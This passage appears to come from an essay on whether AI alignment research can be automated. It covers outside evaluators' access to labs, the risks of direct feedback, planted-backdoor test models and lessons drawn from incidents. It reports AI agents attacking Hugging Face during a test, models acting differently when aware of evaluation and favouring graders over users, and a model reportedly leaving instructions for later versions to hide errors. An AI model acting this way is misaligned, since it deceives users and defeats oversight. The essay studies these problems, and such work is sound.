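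Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI started the programme without being forced to, but concluded that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work, because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused. It is too early to judge what the programme will find, because Transluce's six weeks can't end before late December and Apollo's four months can't end before March 2027.

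Deeper access has already changed what outsiders know. METR's November report on Anthropic, produced under an earlier and separate arrangement, covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz thinks these models rule out the argument, still possible from public models alone, that the pace of progress had barely changed except for a single jump. Alignment researchers without such access are studying models that developers have already surpassed.

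AI agents can help a small outside team read more. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and they relied heavily on agents because there was so much material. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' analysis was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". More agents would not have given the team more time at the offices or access to records that OpenAI chose to withhold.

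### Why direct feedback is dangerous

Some experiments would be too dangerous even for a company with unlimited chips and full access to its own models. Charlie Griffin describes this problem in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute. Researchers learn most from trying something and watching the outcome they care about. They can instead take a safer measurement earlier, but it may not predict that outcome.

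His drug example shows both extremes. Giving a new drug to a patient is very informative, but if the drug is deadly, doctors find out only after it has killed the patient. Testing it on cells in a petri dish harms nobody, but the cells may not respond as a patient would.

Griffin compares this with training an AI system to be economically productive. A developer could reward it for increasing the value of a pretend trading account, then a real one, and then a whole company by any legal means. Each step is closer to what the developer wants, and the financial and legal risk rises gradually. Even at the last step, an irresponsible company could probably fail a few times and learn from it.

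Capability researchers can often check fuzzy work this way too. It is hard to judge a research idea just by reading it, but a good one should eventually raise benchmark scores. Griffin means only that collecting this feedback isn't the dangerous part of making AI more capable. The resulting system may still be misaligned.

The most direct test of whether a superintelligent system is aligned would be to deploy it, but if it were misaligned, people might not survive to correct it. The safe substitutes, such as rewarding agents for research that looks good to human reviewers, may teach the agents to satisfy reviewers instead of solving the problem.

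Showing that a system rarely fails requires repeating a test many times. To be 95 per cent confident that a system causes a disaster less than once in 100 deployments, researchers would need 299 deployments without a disaster. If the true rate were 1 in 100, those deployments would have a 95 per cent chance of causing at least one. A company could test a trading program to the same standard by giving it $1,000 for each of 299 trials and no right to borrow, and would lose at most $299,000.

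Medicine deals with the same trade-off by starting with a few volunteers and low doses, and AI companies can give a model a few permissions and add more as it earns trust. But a drug doesn't act differently because it's being tested, while a capable model might behave well at every stage because it has too little power to gain from misbehaving. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes its earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what they do.

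Capability experiments can be unsafe too. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI paused some training afterwards. Capability researchers working on skills like hacking now face part of the same trade-off. But OpenAI could still study the damage, tighten its controls and resume. The argument about superintelligence is that alignment researchers might not get that chance.

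Griffin thinks automated alignment research can hope to keep up only if people find tasks with fairly safe and fairly direct feedback. If they can't, automation could fail even though alignment was solvable in principle. One reader of the note pointed out that people also struggle to do alignment research without a measurable goal. Using human researchers instead of agents therefore wouldn't remove the problem, though it would also give capability research less help.

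### Whether lessons carry over to the next model

One reply to Griffin is that researchers can study each generation of models on the way to superintelligence, and if the next differs only a little, most of what they learned should still apply. The reader who raised the point about measurable goals also made this case, arguing that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, and that frequent releases make each step smaller.

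The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Chen and colleagues' fixes carried over to larger models, but the method that Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4 did not clearly help. Closely related models can also behave very differently, as Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 did when Anthropic reconstructed its security incidents. That change was an improvement, but a change that large could just as easily make behaviour worse.

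In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research also found that as reinforcement learning goes on, a model can increasingly favour what its grader prefers over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leaders have said they want. A test partway through training may therefore give a better result than the same test would on the finished model.

Capabilities don't always rise smoothly either, as the sudden run of solved Erdős problems showed. A jump in mathematics is harmless in itself, but a similar jump in recognising tests or avoiding human control would invalidate lessons from the previous model, even if general benchmark scores had risen only a little.

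Faster progress also leaves less time to learn each lesson. At the roughly doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a three-month study ends after about six months' worth of progress at the old pace. AI labour could help by shortening the study, provided that people can interpret the results as fast as agents produce them.

### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers can also create the failure they want to study. They might train a small model to behave normally until it sees a secret phrase, and then ask a second team, which doesn't know the phrase, to find the fault. The first team knows the answer, so it can tell the second whether its methods worked. A weak model in a closed laboratory can also do little harm. This exercise is probably the best candidate so far for the kind of task Griffin is looking for. Agents could build thousands of such models with many different faults.

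The method assumes that a planted fault resembles one that arises on its own, and researchers don't always succeed in planting what they intended. A summary on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that training a model on invented documents only sometimes gives it a genuine belief in what they describe. In other cases the model presumably learns to repeat a claim without relying on it, and a tool that detects the repetition might miss a belief the model acts on.

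Tools for examining the inside of models have had mixed results. One such tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary words. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with an alignment researcher, these oracles can recover information that a model is hiding, but they also make up explanations. The researcher thought the oracles might detect a hidden trigger after it had gone off, but was less hopeful that they could find one that was still inactive. A system waiting for a chance to misbehave would have a trigger that was still inactive.

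Agents can't remove the remaining difficulty, which is testing tools on more capable models. Planting a fault in a weak model shows only how well a tool works on weak models. To test the tool on a system more capable than people, somebody would have to build a misaligned one on purpose, which nobody should do.

### Learning from real incidents

Accidents give researchers evidence they could not have created safely. After Mythos 5 broke into outside systems, Anthropic turned the incident into a test that researchers could repeat without harming anyone. Agents are well suited to this work because the failure is already known and the task is to reproduce it under many conditions.

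Learning this way assumes that small failures come before large ones and have the same causes. There have been plenty of small failures so far. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegation is untested, and an incident can be anything from an attack on another company to something much more minor. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a Russian news article, reports that OpenAI discovered GPT-5.6 Sol had left instructions during training for later versions of itself to hide errors from users. If the report is accurate, researchers who study each generation separately could miss what one passes on to the next.

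Companies also have to notice incidents and disclose them. WYSO reports that independent researchers found more cases of OpenAI's agents going rogue, and that the researchers say the company knew about these cases and kept them quiet. Anthropic's first search of its own records missed one of its four incidents. More agents could search far more records, and outside evaluators could make it harder to keep a finding quiet. Neither would help much against a model good at hiding its actions. A company that saw fewer incidents each year could not tell from the count alone whether its models had become safer or better at hiding their actions.
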